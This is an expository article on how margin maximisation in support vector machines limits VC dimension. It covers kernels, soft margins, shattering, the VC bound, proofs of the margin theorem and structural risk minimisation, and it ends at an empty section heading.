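# Margin maximisation in support vector machines as a method of controlling VC dimension

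## Separating hyperplanes, support vector machines and the VC bound

A support vector machine is a machine learning method that sorts objects into two classes after training on labelled examples. It represents each object as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A scanned digit of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, becomes a point in 256 dimensions. Training finds the hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that separates the two classes and lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

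Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the idea of margin maximisation in Moscow in the 1960s, and Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs turned it into a practical tool in the 1990s. Vapnik explained its success using the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how freely a class of classifiers can fit arbitrary labels. Requiring a wide gap between the classes reduces that freedom, so a good fit to the examples is less likely to be luck. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, because gradient descent, the usual way of training them, often produces wide gaps as well.

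### Training error and true error

Suppose there are n training examples, each a point x with a label y that is either +1 or −1. In the standard setting, which Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, lays out, the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution that nobody knows, and new cases come from the same distribution. A classifier f assigns +1 or −1 to every point in the space. It has two error rates:

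training error = the fraction of the n examples with f(x) ≠ y

true error = the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new draw (x, y)

Vapnik calls the error rate on the training examples the "empirical risk" and the probability of error on a new example the "risk". Practitioners can compute the empirical risk directly, but the risk depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so they estimate it with the test error, the fraction of mistakes on held-out examples.

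A classifier can easily get a low training error by memorising the training data. In *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, Burges (1998) compares a machine with too much capacity to a botanist with a photographic memory, who decides that a new tree is not a tree because its number of leaves matches nothing she has seen. Her lazy brother, who calls anything green a tree, represents a machine with too little capacity.

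### The hard-margin problem

A linear classifier has the form f(x) = sign(w·x + b). The weight vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, and the number b shifts the hyperplane away from the origin. A point x lies at distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from it, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the classifier gets every training point right, then y(w·x + b) is positive for all of them, and the margin γ is the smallest distance:

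γ = minimum over the training points of y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖

When one hyperplane separates the data strictly, infinitely many do. The hard-margin support vector machine is the one with the largest γ.

To turn this into a problem that a computer can solve, notice that multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the hyperplane nor γ. That leaves the scale free, and the convenient choice is the one at which the nearest training point has y(w·x + b) = 1. Every training point then satisfies y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, and the nearest lies at distance 1/‖w‖. So γ = 1/‖w‖, and making the margin as large as possible means making ‖w‖ as small as possible. Squaring the length gives a smoother function with the same minimum:

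minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, n

At the solution, at least one constraint holds with equality, since otherwise we could scale down w and b. The nearest points on the two sides are equally far from the hyperplane, because otherwise moving the hyperplane away from the closer side would widen the margin. The empty gap is therefore 2γ wide. Burges calls this full width, 2/‖w‖, the "margin", so his formulas differ from the ones here by factors of two. The objective is a convex quadratic and the constraints are linear, so every local minimum is a global one.

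Take four points at the corners of a square, with label +1 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and label −1 at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The maximum-margin solution is the vertical axis, given by w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and its margin is γ = 1. The tilted line x₁ + ½x₂ = 0 also has zero training error, but it passes within 0.45 of two corners.

The solution always has the form

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

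and λᵢ is zero for every point that lies beyond the edge of the gap. The points with λᵢ > 0 are the support vectors. Delete all the others, train again, and the same hyperplane comes out. In the square, setting every λᵢ to ¼ gives w = (1, 0), but so does setting ½ for the two upper corners and zero for the lower ones. The hyperplane is unique; the list of support vectors need not be.

According to Chervonenkis (2013), in *Early History of Support Vector Machines*, work on these machines began in 1962 and was first published in 1964. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1964), in *On a Class of Perceptrons*, looked for a unit vector, the "generalized portrait" of a pattern, whose smallest inner product with the examples of that pattern is as large as possible while its inner products with examples of other patterns stay lower. They proved that this vector is unique and is a weighted sum of a few "extreme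 vectors", later called support vectors.

### Kernels and soft margins

Many classes have no flat boundary between them. One remedy is to compute new features from the old ones, through some map Φ, and to look for a hyperplane in the larger feature space. Done directly this soon becomes unaffordable, but the support vector problem has a second form, its dual, that avoids the expense. Substituting the sum for w gives a problem in the coefficients λ alone:

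maximise Σᵢ λᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼ yᵢyⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ = 0

The training points appear here only in inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, so working in the feature space requires only the values Φ(xᵢ)·Φ(xⱼ). A kernel is a function K(x, z) that returns Φ(x)·Φ(z) without computing Φ(x) or Φ(z).

The degree-two polynomial kernel in the plane is K(x, z) = (x·z)². Multiplying out gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

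which is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(z) for Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). A plane in this three-dimensional space corresponds to a curve in the original one. With w = (1, 0, 1) and b = −1, for instance, the boundary is x₁² + x₂² = 1, so a "linear" classifier now separates the inside of a circle from the outside. New points need no explicit Φ either, since the classifier is sign(Σᵢ λᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b), with a term for each support vector.

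*A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) combined kernels with the maximum-margin hyperplane. According to Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, Bernhard Boser had three months before he and Guyon, his wife, moved to Berkeley, and he decided to use them to implement Vapnik's 1960s algorithm. Vapnik suggested adding products of features. Guyon instead proposed a kernel, borrowed from the "potential functions" of Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. Vapnik at first resisted because those three had belonged to a rival team at his Moscow institute.

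Burges calculates that the kernel (x·z)⁴ has a feature space of 183,181,376 dimensions for 256-pixel images, but evaluating the kernel takes only one inner product of 256 terms and a fourth power. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²) has a feature space with infinitely many dimensions, yet training takes about as long.

The hard margin has a weakness of its own. If no hyperplane separates the data the problem has no solution, and even when one does, a single mislabelled point near the boundary can swing the hyperplane a long way. Boser and colleagues dealt with such points by removing them. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced the soft margin, which lets points violate the constraints at a price. Each point gets a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, and in its now common form the problem becomes

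minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

A point with ξᵢ between 0 and 1 lies inside the gap but on the correct side, and one with ξᵢ above 1 is a training error. The sum of the slacks is therefore at least the number of training errors. Penalising that number would be more direct, but Cortes and Vapnik point out that minimising it is in general NP-complete, so no fast algorithm for it is known.

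The user sets C, which determines how heavily violations are penalised. A smaller C gives a wider gap with more violations. The only change to the dual problem from the hard-margin case is an upper bound, λᵢ ≤ C, on the weight of each point. With a soft margin, 1/‖w‖ is still half the width of the gap, but it is no longer the distance to the nearest training point, since points may now lie inside the gap.

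### Shattering and VC dimension

None of this explains why the widest gap should give a low true error. Cortes and Vapnik call this the conceptual problem, as distinct from the technical problem that kernels solve. In a space of a billion dimensions, many hyperplanes may separate the training data, and not all of them will classify new cases well. Vapnik's answer depends on a measure of capacity.

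A class of classifiers shatters a set of m points if its classifiers can produce all 2ᵐ possible labellings of the points. The VC dimension h of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size.

Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that form a triangle. Two of the eight labellings give all three points the same label, and any line that misses the triangle produces them. The other six single out one corner, which a line can always separate from the other two. Three points in a row cannot be shattered, since no line separates the middle one from both its neighbours, but the VC dimension is still at least three because it requires only one shattered set of that size.

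For any four points in the plane, some labelling cannot be separated by a line. Either one point lies within the (possibly flat) triangle formed by the other three, or the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. In the first case, no line separates the points if the enclosed point is labelled +1 and the rest −1, because any half-plane that contains the three outer points contains the whole triangle. In the second case, no line separates them if opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels, because the two diagonals would have to lie on opposite sides of the line, yet they cross. So h = 3 for lines in the plane.

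Hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. They can shatter the d + 1 points made up of the origin and the d unit vectors along the axes. Suppose the origin has label y₀ and the unit vectors have labels y₁, …, y_d, where each label is ±1. With w = (y₁, …, y_d) and b = y₀/2, the value of w·x + b is y₀/2 at the origin and yᵢ + y₀/2 at the i-th unit vector, and both have the right sign.

For any d + 2 points x₁, x₂, …, there are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, with Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ aᵢ = 0, because these are only d + 1 equations in d + 2 unknowns. Label a point +1 if its aᵢ is positive and −1 otherwise. If a hyperplane produced this labelling, no term of Σ aᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) would be negative and at least one would be positive. But the sum equals w·(Σ aᵢxᵢ) + b(Σ aᵢ), which is zero, so no hyperplane can produce the labelling.

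A hyperplane also takes d + 1 numbers to write down, which makes it tempting to read VC dimension as a count of parameters. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto call the near-match a coincidence, and a well-known example shows why. Burges credits it to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. Their classifiers act on single numbers and have one parameter α:

f(x) = sign(sin(αx))

Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, as many as you like, and choose any labels. The setting

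α = π(1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over every i whose label is −1)

produces them all. For the labels +1, −1, +1 it gives α = π(1 + 100) = 101π. The three values of αx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. In general, at the j-th point the terms with i > j add whole turns and leave the sine alone, the term i = j adds half a turn exactly when the label is −1, and the remaining terms add too little to change the sign. One parameter, then, and infinite VC dimension. Yet this class cannot give the labels +1, +1, −1, +1 to the four evenly spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4. VC dimension records the best case over all placements of the points, and a class may be helpless on others.

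### The VC bound

VC dimension matters because it limits how far training error can stray from true error. In the form that Burges gives, with natural logarithms, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

true error ≤ training error + √{ [ h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4) ] / n }

For a single classifier that someone picks before seeing any data, training error is an ordinary sample frequency, and the chance that it misses the true error by more than ε shrinks exponentially with nε². A learner picks the classifier afterwards, so the guarantee has to cover the whole class at once. What makes this possible for an infinite class is that only its labellings of a finite sample count. A class of VC dimension h can produce at most (en/h)ʰ labellings of n points once n is at least h, where e ≈ 2.718, and for large n this is far fewer than 2ⁿ. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary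 second sample of equal size, which turns n into 2n. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, states the result as

P(training and true error differ by more than ε for some classifier in the class) < (2en/h)ʰ · exp(−ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for ε gives the square root above, apart from the 4, which comes from a slightly different derivation.

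The bound assumes that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution. It also assumes that the function class is fixed before anyone sees the data. The user may search that class as hard as they like for a low training error, because the bound holds for all its members simultaneously.

With n = 10,000 examples, η = 0.05 and zero training error, the bound on true error is about 0.10 for h = 10, 0.25 for h = 100 and 0.63 for h = 1,000. Above h ≈ 3,700 the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative. At a fixed training error, a lower h always gives a lower bound. Structural risk minimisation, Vapnik's method of choosing between classes, is based on this relationship.

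The VC bound is only an upper bound, and it can fail with probability up to η, which is why Burges objects to the older name "guaranteed risk". A class with a higher VC dimension h can still contain the better classifier. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, has zero training error and infinite VC dimension, so the bound is uninformative, but the rule can still work well.

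Support vector machines with polynomial kernels look like a similar case. Hyperplanes in the feature space of Burges's degree-four kernel have a VC dimension of 183,181,377, and it would take nearly 500 million training images to bring the bound below 1. Cortes and Vapnik had 7,300 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. As they raised the degree of the polynomial from two to seven, the feature space grew from about 33,000 dimensions to about 10¹⁶, but the test error stayed between 4.2 and 4.7 per cent. VC dimension can explain this stable error only if the relevant h is far smaller than the number of dimensions, and Vapnik claims that the margin makes it so.

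## Why a wide margin limits how many points can be shattered

Under the ordinary definition of shattering, a hyperplane counts even if it passes within a hair's breadth of the points. Vapnik's theorem uses a stricter definition. Fix a margin γ in advance, and accept a labelling only if some hyperplane produces it while staying at least γ away from every point. Hyperplanes shatter a set of points with margin γ if they can produce every labelling in this way. For points in d-dimensional space that all lie in a ball of radius R, the VC dimension h of these hyperplanes satisfies

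h ≤ min(⌈R²/γ²⌉, d) + 1

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. (The theorem concerns only points outside the gap, and Vapnik leaves the label of any point inside it undefined.)

The same theorem appears in several notations. Burges writes the ratio as D²/M², where D is the diameter of the ball and M is the full width of the gap. Since D = 2R and M = 2γ, this equals R²/γ². Hush and Scovel (2001), in *On the VC Dimension of Bounded Margin Classifiers*, write it as 4r²/ρ², where r is the radius and ρ is the width of the gap. This also equals R²/γ².

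Without a margin, h is d + 1, so the theorem improves on this only when R²/γ² is smaller than d, or roughly when γ is larger than R/√d. Relative to R, this threshold shrinks as d grows. For images of 256 pixels, the margin has to exceed about a sixteenth of the radius. In the 183-million-dimensional feature space of Burges's degree-four kernel, it has to exceed only about 1/13,500 of the radius.

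### The proof for hyperplanes through the origin

Gurvits (1997), in *A Note on a Scale-Sensitive Dimension of Linear Bounded Functionals*, used random labels to give a very short proof of Vapnik's result. Lecture notes on *Complexity bounds for separating hyperplanes* give a similar argument for hyperplanes through the origin, and MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension for linear classifiers* gives one for the fat-shattering dimension, a margin-based variant of VC dimension.

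Suppose that hyperplanes through the origin shatter m points x₁, …, xₘ with margin γ, and that every point lies within distance R of the origin. Choose any labelling y₁, …, yₘ. Some hyperplane produces it with margin γ, so there is a vector u of length 1, perpendicular to that hyperplane, with

yᵢ(u·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i

Adding up these m inequalities gives u·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≥ γm. The inner product of a unit vector with another vector never exceeds the length of the other vector (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

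γm ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖

Reflecting every point with label −1 through the origin gives m points that each have a component of at least γ in the direction u, so their sum has a component of at least γm in that direction. Shattering requires this for each of the 2ᵐ labellings, though u may differ between labellings.

Now choose the labels by tossing a fair coin for each point. Because yᵢ² = 1, the squared length of the sum expands to

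‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + Σ yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. Two independent coins agree half the time, so yᵢyⱼ is +1 as often as −1, and the last sum averages to zero. What remains is Σ ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most mR². Some labelling must do no better than the average, and for that labelling

γ²m² ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖² ≤ mR²

Dividing by γ²m leaves m ≤ R²/γ².

The sum with random labels is a random walk of m steps, each no longer than R. The steps largely cancel, so the walk typically ends no further than about R√m from its start. Separating the points with margin γ requires a distance of at least γm. Both conditions can hold when m is small, but γm grows faster than R√m and exceeds it once m is greater than R²/γ². This limit on m does not depend on the number of dimensions, and it stays finite even in an infinite-dimensional space, as MLweb notes for its version.

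This limit cannot be improved in general, because some sets of points reach it. Suppose m points lie at distance R from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions. For every labelling yᵢ = ±1, the sum Σyᵢxᵢ has length R√m, and the unit vector u in its direction satisfies yᵢ(u·xᵢ) = R/√m for every point. Hyperplanes through the origin therefore shatter these m points with margin γ = R/√m, which gives R²/γ² = m.

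### What an offset changes

For hyperplanes with an offset b, write c for b/‖w‖. Adding up the inequalities now gives

γm ≤ u·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) + c Σ yᵢ

The offset c matters because, in a support vector machine, it depends on the labels. When most labels are +1, a large c can supply much of the required total. If c were the same for every labelling, the offset would make no difference. Reversing all the labels would change the sign of c Σ yᵢ but not the length of Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one of the two opposite labellings would have c Σ yᵢ ≤ 0, and the earlier inequality would hold for both.

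Hush and Scovel remove the offset by averaging over fewer labellings. If m is even, consider only the balanced ones, with m/2 labels of each kind. Then Σ yᵢ = 0 and the term with c disappears. The labels are no longer independent, however. Once one point has the label +1, the other m − 1 points include one more −1 than +1, so the product yᵢyⱼ averages −1/(m − 1) instead of zero. Put the origin at the centre of the ball, which the offset makes possible without loss. The average of ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖² over the balanced labellings is then

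[m/(m − 1)] Σ ‖xᵢ‖² − [1/(m − 1)] ‖Σ xᵢ‖² ≤ m²R²/(m − 1)

Some balanced labelling does no better than this average, so γ²m² ≤ m²R²/(m − 1), and therefore m ≤ R²/γ² + 1.

The offset allows one extra point to be shattered. For example, hyperplanes with an offset and γ = R can shatter two points at opposite ends of a diameter of the ball. A hyperplane through the centre gives the points different labels, and one off to the side gives them the same label. Without an offset, hyperplanes must pass through the origin, and with γ = R they can shatter only one point.

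An odd number of points has no balanced labelling. Hush and Scovel instead take groups of (m + 1)/2 and (m − 1)/2 points and compare the average of one group with the average of the other, which again cancels the offset. The result is that m points can be shattered only if

R²/γ² ≥ (m − 1)²(m + 1)/m²

The theorem rounds up because the right-hand side is slightly less than m − 1 but more than m − 2. Many statements of the theorem round R²/γ² down, and Hush and Scovel credit Burges with noticing that this is wrong. For m = 3, the requirement is R²/γ² ≥ 16/9, or about 1.78. At exactly that ratio, rounding down would allow only two points, but hyperplanes can shatter three. The gap between the right-hand side and m − 1 shrinks as m grows, and for m = 101 the requirement is 99.99 instead of 100.

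The d in the theorem comes from the standard bound on the VC dimension of hyperplanes. Hyperplanes that shatter a set with a margin also shatter it in the ordinary sense, so the set has at most d + 1 points.

### The regular simplex

Vapnik's original proof was geometrical and used convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. For two points it is a segment, and for three it is a filled triangle. The widest gap that a hyperplane can leave between two groups of points equals the shortest distance between their convex hulls. The labelling that brings the two hulls closest together therefore determines the largest margin with which hyperplanes can shatter a given set of points. The problem is to place m points in the ball so that this worst labelling leaves as wide a gap as possible.

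The natural guess for the best arrangement is a regular simplex with its corners on the surface of the ball. The corners of a regular simplex are all equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Vapnik took this arrangement to be the best because of its symmetry, but symmetry alone is a weak reason, since the best solution to a symmetrical problem is sometimes asymmetrical. Burges based his own proof of the theorem on the same assumption, and remarked in 1998 that as far as he knew nobody had proved the assumption rigorously.

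Hush and Scovel proved this three years later by treating the problem as a game. One player places m points in the ball and wants a wide gap. The other divides the points into two groups, picks a point in each group's convex hull, and wants these two points to be close together. Suppose the second player divides the points at random into halves, or as nearly as possible if m is odd, and picks the centroid (the average position) of each group. The average squared distance between the centroids is then a fixed multiple of Σ ‖xᵢ‖², with positions measured from the centre of mass of all the points. That sum is at most mR², and the regular simplex attains this maximum, so no arrangement does better than the simplex against this strategy.

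Against the simplex, moreover, the second player has no better strategy. The centroids are the closest points of the two hulls, and equal halves bring the hulls closer together than any other division. Combining the two facts gives, for any arrangement of m points in the ball,

narrowest gap² ≤ average squared distance between centroids ≤ narrowest gap² of the regular simplex

which proves Vapnik's assumption. The argument with balanced labels is Hush and Scovel's second proof, and it leads to the same numbers.

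Finding the gap for the simplex itself takes only a short calculation. Put the m corners on the m coordinate axes of an m-dimensional space, each at distance a from the origin. They lie on a sphere of radius R around their common centroid if a² = R²m/(m − 1). Divide them into groups of s and m − s corners. A point in the first hull has coordinates ap₁, …, apₛ on the axes of its own group and zero on the others, where the weights pᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. A point in the second hull has the same form on the other axes, with weights qⱼ. The two points have no axis in common, so their squared distance is

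a²(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qⱼ²)

This is smallest when the weights within each group are equal, and it is then a²(1/s + 1/(m − s)). Averaging s corners reduces the squared distance from the origin from a² to a²/s, so large groups have centroids close to the origin and therefore close to each other. With two equal halves, the squared distance is 4R²/(m − 1), which gives

γ = R/√(m − 1)

Solving for m gives R²/γ² + 1 once more.

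The corners themselves do not come close together. In a ball of radius 1, the distances are as follows.

| Corners of the simplex | Distance between two corners | Gap between one corner and the rest | Gap between two equal halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

A hyperplane can separate any single corner from all the others with a wide gap, however many corners there are. The divisions that limit shattering are the even ones, with half the corners on each side. Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, illustrates this with a globe. One group of points lies at northern latitudes and the other at southern ones, with different longitudes so that individual points are far apart. Averaging each group cancels the differences in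 longitude, leaving only the small difference in latitude between the two centroids.

### A disc and a billion dimensions

Burges gives a small example in the plane. All points lie in a disc of diameter 2, so R = 1, and lines have to leave a gap of width M between the two labels. The best place for three points is at the corners of an equilateral triangle on the edge of the disc. Its sides are √3 ≈ 1.73 long, but the labelling that matters separates one corner from the opposite side, and that distance is the height of the triangle, 3/2. Lines can therefore shatter three points if M is at most 3/2. For wider gaps they can shatter two, placed at opposite ends of a diameter, until M exceeds the diameter itself. Beyond that, no two points in the disc are far enough apart to have different labels, and only one can be shattered. (Burges counts M = 2 as a one-point case, but the two ends of a diameter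 then lie exactly on the edges of the gap, just as the corners of the triangle do at M = 3/2.)

The theorem's limit is slightly too high in two of these cases. When M = 1.6, the ratio D²/M² is 1.56, which rounds up to 2 and gives a limit of three points, but lines with this margin can shatter only two. When M is above 2, the limit is two points and the true number is one. When the ratio is a whole number no greater than d, the limit is exact or, as with M = 2, can be reached by points on the edges of the gap.

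In the plane, a margin can lower the VC dimension by at most two, from three to one. The reduction can be far larger in the feature spaces for which Vapnik needed the theorem. The degree-four polynomials that Cortes and Vapnik used on postal digits have a feature space of about a billion dimensions, where unrestricted hyperplanes have a VC dimension of about a billion. Suppose that the data there lie in a ball whose radius is ten times the margin. Then R²/γ² = 100, and the VC dimension is at most 101. It is exactly 101, because the 101 corners of a regular simplex can be shattered with a ratio of only 99.99. Any 102 points in the ball have at least one labelling that no hyperplane with this margin can produce.

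The limit depends on the square of the ratio of the radius to the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the limit. A margin of a tenth of the radius gives a limit of 101 points. The limit falls to 26 if the margin is a fifth of the radius and rises to 401 if it is a twentieth. These limits would be the same in a space of a million dimensions, or of infinitely many.

### Scale, units and kernels

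The width of a margin matters only relative to the spread of the data. Changing the units from centimetres to millimetres, for example, multiplies every coordinate by ten. The maximum-margin hyperplane still separates the same points, and its margin becomes ten times as wide. But the ball around the data also becomes ten times as wide, so R/γ does not change, and neither does the number of points that hyperplanes can shatter. Mount therefore treats the margin as a dimensionless quantity, the width of the gap divided by the diameter of the ball.

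Rescaling a single feature, however, can change the ratio R²/γ². The square from the hard-margin example, with corners (±1, ±1), has margin 1 and radius √2, so its ratio is 2. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold moves the corners to (±1, ±10), which leaves the margin at 1 but raises both R² and the ratio to 101. Stretching the first coordinate instead gives a margin of 10 and a ratio of 1.01. The ratio falls with more spread in directions that help to separate the classes and rises with more spread in other directions. In two dimensions the VC dimension cannot exceed three anyway, but with many features the choice of units can decide whether the theorem gives a useful limit.

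Changing the kernel maps the points into a different feature space, which changes both R and γ. A wider margin under one kernel than under another is therefore not evidence of a lower VC dimension. With the Gaussian kernel K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), for example, K(x, x) = 1 for every point, so all the data lie at distance 1 from the origin in the feature space and R is at most 1. The squared distance between two points there is 2 − 2K(x, z).

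If σ is much smaller than the distances between the data points, K(x, z) is nearly zero for every pair. The n training points then lie in almost perpendicular directions and form a nearly regular simplex, so a hyperplane can separate them under any labelling. Burges uses this construction to prove that machines with Gaussian kernels have infinite VC dimension when neither the margin nor the placing of the data is restricted. This is consistent with the margin theorem, because the margin shrinks as points are added. For two classes of equal size the margin is 1/√n, so R²/γ² is n − 1 and the theorem's upper limit on the VC dimension is n. With 10,000 training points, the margin is 0.01 and the limit is 10,000, so the theorem does not exclude any labelling of the training set.

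As σ increases, the points move closer together in the feature space. Both R and γ eventually shrink towards zero, so the margin alone doesn't determine how R/γ changes. If a hyperplane separates the classes in the original space, R and γ shrink in proportion when σ is very large, and R/γ approaches the value it has without a kernel. If no hyperplane separates them, γ shrinks faster than R and the ratio grows without limit.

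Comparing kernels therefore requires the radius as well as the margin, and Burges shows that kernel values are enough to find the radius too. The smallest ball around the data has a squared radius equal to the maximum of

Σᵢ λᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

This is a quadratic problem much like the one that finds the hyperplane, and Burges notes that a program for training support vector machines needs only small changes to solve it.

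## Maximising the margin as the low-capacity way to reduce the VC bound

The VC bound on true error is the sum of the training error and a capacity term, which grows with the VC dimension h. A learner can lower the bound by reducing either term. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, describes both approaches and pairs each with a type of machine.

Vapnik describes neural networks as holding the capacity term fixed and minimising the training error. The designer picks an architecture (its layers, units and connections), which determines h, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the number of errors without changing h. Support vector machines instead minimise the capacity term while holding the training error fixed, usually at zero. They start from a class rich enough to separate the data, such as the hyperplanes in a billion-dimensional feature space, and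 take their solution from what Vapnik calls the "subset with the smallest VC dimension".

A network's designer has to choose a suitable VC dimension h before training starts. If h is too high for the number of examples, the network may fit them all and still do badly on new ones, and if h is too low, it cannot fit them. Vapnik concludes that the architecture has to reflect prior knowledge of the problem. Gradient descent may also stop at a poor local minimum, depending on the initial weights. Vapnik therefore writes that networks are "not well-controlled learning machines", though he grants that they often give good results. A support vector machine has one optimal hyperplane, and its designer doesn't have to guess h beforehand but still has to choose the kernel, which Burges calls "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters".

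In his book, Vapnik calls the two approaches the first and second strategy. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, call them Strategy 1 and Strategy 2 and credit a 2007 textbook by Cherkassky and Mulier. Descriptive names are easier to keep apart, so this section calls the approach Vapnik attributes to networks the fixed-capacity strategy and the one he attributes to support vector machines the low-capacity strategy.

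Pairing neural networks with fixed capacity fits how people mostly trained them at the time, but a network's capacity need not be fixed. Earlier in the 1990s, Vapnik himself had listed three ways to vary it, which were changing the number of hidden units, limiting the length of the weight vector, and blurring the input images. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, by Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, added that starting with small weights and stopping training early has much the same effect as penalising large weights. Lee and Cherkassky go further and say that large modern networks follow the low-capacity strategy.

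### Structural risk minimisation

Both strategies are special cases of structural risk minimisation, Vapnik's general recipe for balancing the two terms. It begins with a series of nested classes of classifiers,

S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ S₃ ⊂ …, with VC dimensions h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ h₃ ≤ …

Structural risk minimisation finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each class, adds the capacity term for that class to that error, and selects the classifier with the lowest sum.

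Polynomial boundaries of rising degree form such a series. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives the VC dimension of degree-D polynomials in d variables as the binomial coefficient "d + D choose d". In the plane this is 3 for straight lines, 6 for conic sections and 10 for cubic curves. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the capacity terms are 0.058, 0.077 and 0.095. Suppose that the best line gets 12 per cent of the training examples wrong, the best conic 4 per cent and the best cubic 3.5 per cent. Adding the capacity terms to these error rates gives bounds of 0.178, 0.117 and 0.130. Structural risk minimisation therefore selects the conic, since the cubic lowers the training error by only 0.005 but raises the capacity term by 0.018.

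Each class in the series contains the smaller ones, so as the classes grow, the lowest training error falls or stays the same while the capacity term rises. The capacity term hardly matters when there are very many examples. Vapnik considers a sample small when n/h is below 20, and a low training error alone is then weak evidence of a low true error.

Choosing between classes after seeing the data loosens the bound only slightly, provided that the user listed the classes beforehand. With K classes, replacing η by η/K keeps the total chance of failure to at most η. For n = 10,000 and h = 101, a list of 100 classes raises the capacity term only from 0.253 to 0.254. Choosing a good series of classes is harder. Guyon and colleagues say that it should reflect the designer's prior knowledge, and that each reduction in h should increase the training error as little as possible. They find few other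 guidelines in the theory.

### Ordering hyperplanes by the length of w

Support vector machines use a series based on the margin. At the scale of the hard-margin problem γ = 1/‖w‖, so R²/γ² equals R²‖w‖². Vapnik lets Sₖ contain the hyperplanes with

R²‖w‖² ≤ k

and the margin theorem then limits the VC dimension of Sₖ to min(⌈k⌉, d) + 1. Raising k admits longer weight vectors, which means narrower margins.

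Lee and Cherkassky treat all classifiers with the same training error as one "equivalence class". The first term of the bound is constant within this class, so a classifier's place in the ordering depends only on ‖w‖². The hard-margin problem minimises ½‖w‖² over the hyperplanes that make no training errors, so its solution is the zero-error hyperplane in the smallest Sₖ.

The square with corners (±1, ±1) illustrates the ordering. Its maximum-margin line has w = (1, 0), and R² = 2, so the line enters the series at k = 2. The tilted line x₁ + ½x₂ = 0 also makes no errors, but y(w·x + b) is ½ at its nearest corners. Raising that value to 1 requires w = (2, 1), so ‖w‖² = 5 and the tilted line enters only at k = 10. In the plane, both values of k give the same bound, h ≤ 3. The difference matters in feature spaces with many more dimensions than R²/γ².

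Reducing the dimension d would also lower the limit. *Risk Minimization and Minimum Description for Linear Discriminant Functions* compares support vector machines with methods that minimise the number of dimensions. Kernel machines rely on the margin instead of reducing the dimension.

The required margin depends on the number of examples. The following figures are for n = 10,000, 95 per cent confidence, R = 1 and a feature space with enough dimensions for the margin to set the limit on the VC dimension.

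| Margin | Limit on h | Capacity term | Alternative bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 401 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 2,501 | 0.88 | above 1 |

When the training error is zero, the bound equals the capacity term. A margin of 0.1 limits the true error to about 0.25, and a margin of 0.05 limits it to about 0.44. For margins below about 0.016, the bound exceeds 1.

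The last column comes from another of Vapnik's bounds, which for zero training error reduces to

true error ≤ 4[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / n

This is four times the square of the capacity term. It is roughly proportional to h/n instead of √(h/n), so it falls faster as the margin widens. It is smaller than the capacity term only when that term is below ¼, and the two are almost equal at a margin of 0.1.

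### Trading errors for margin

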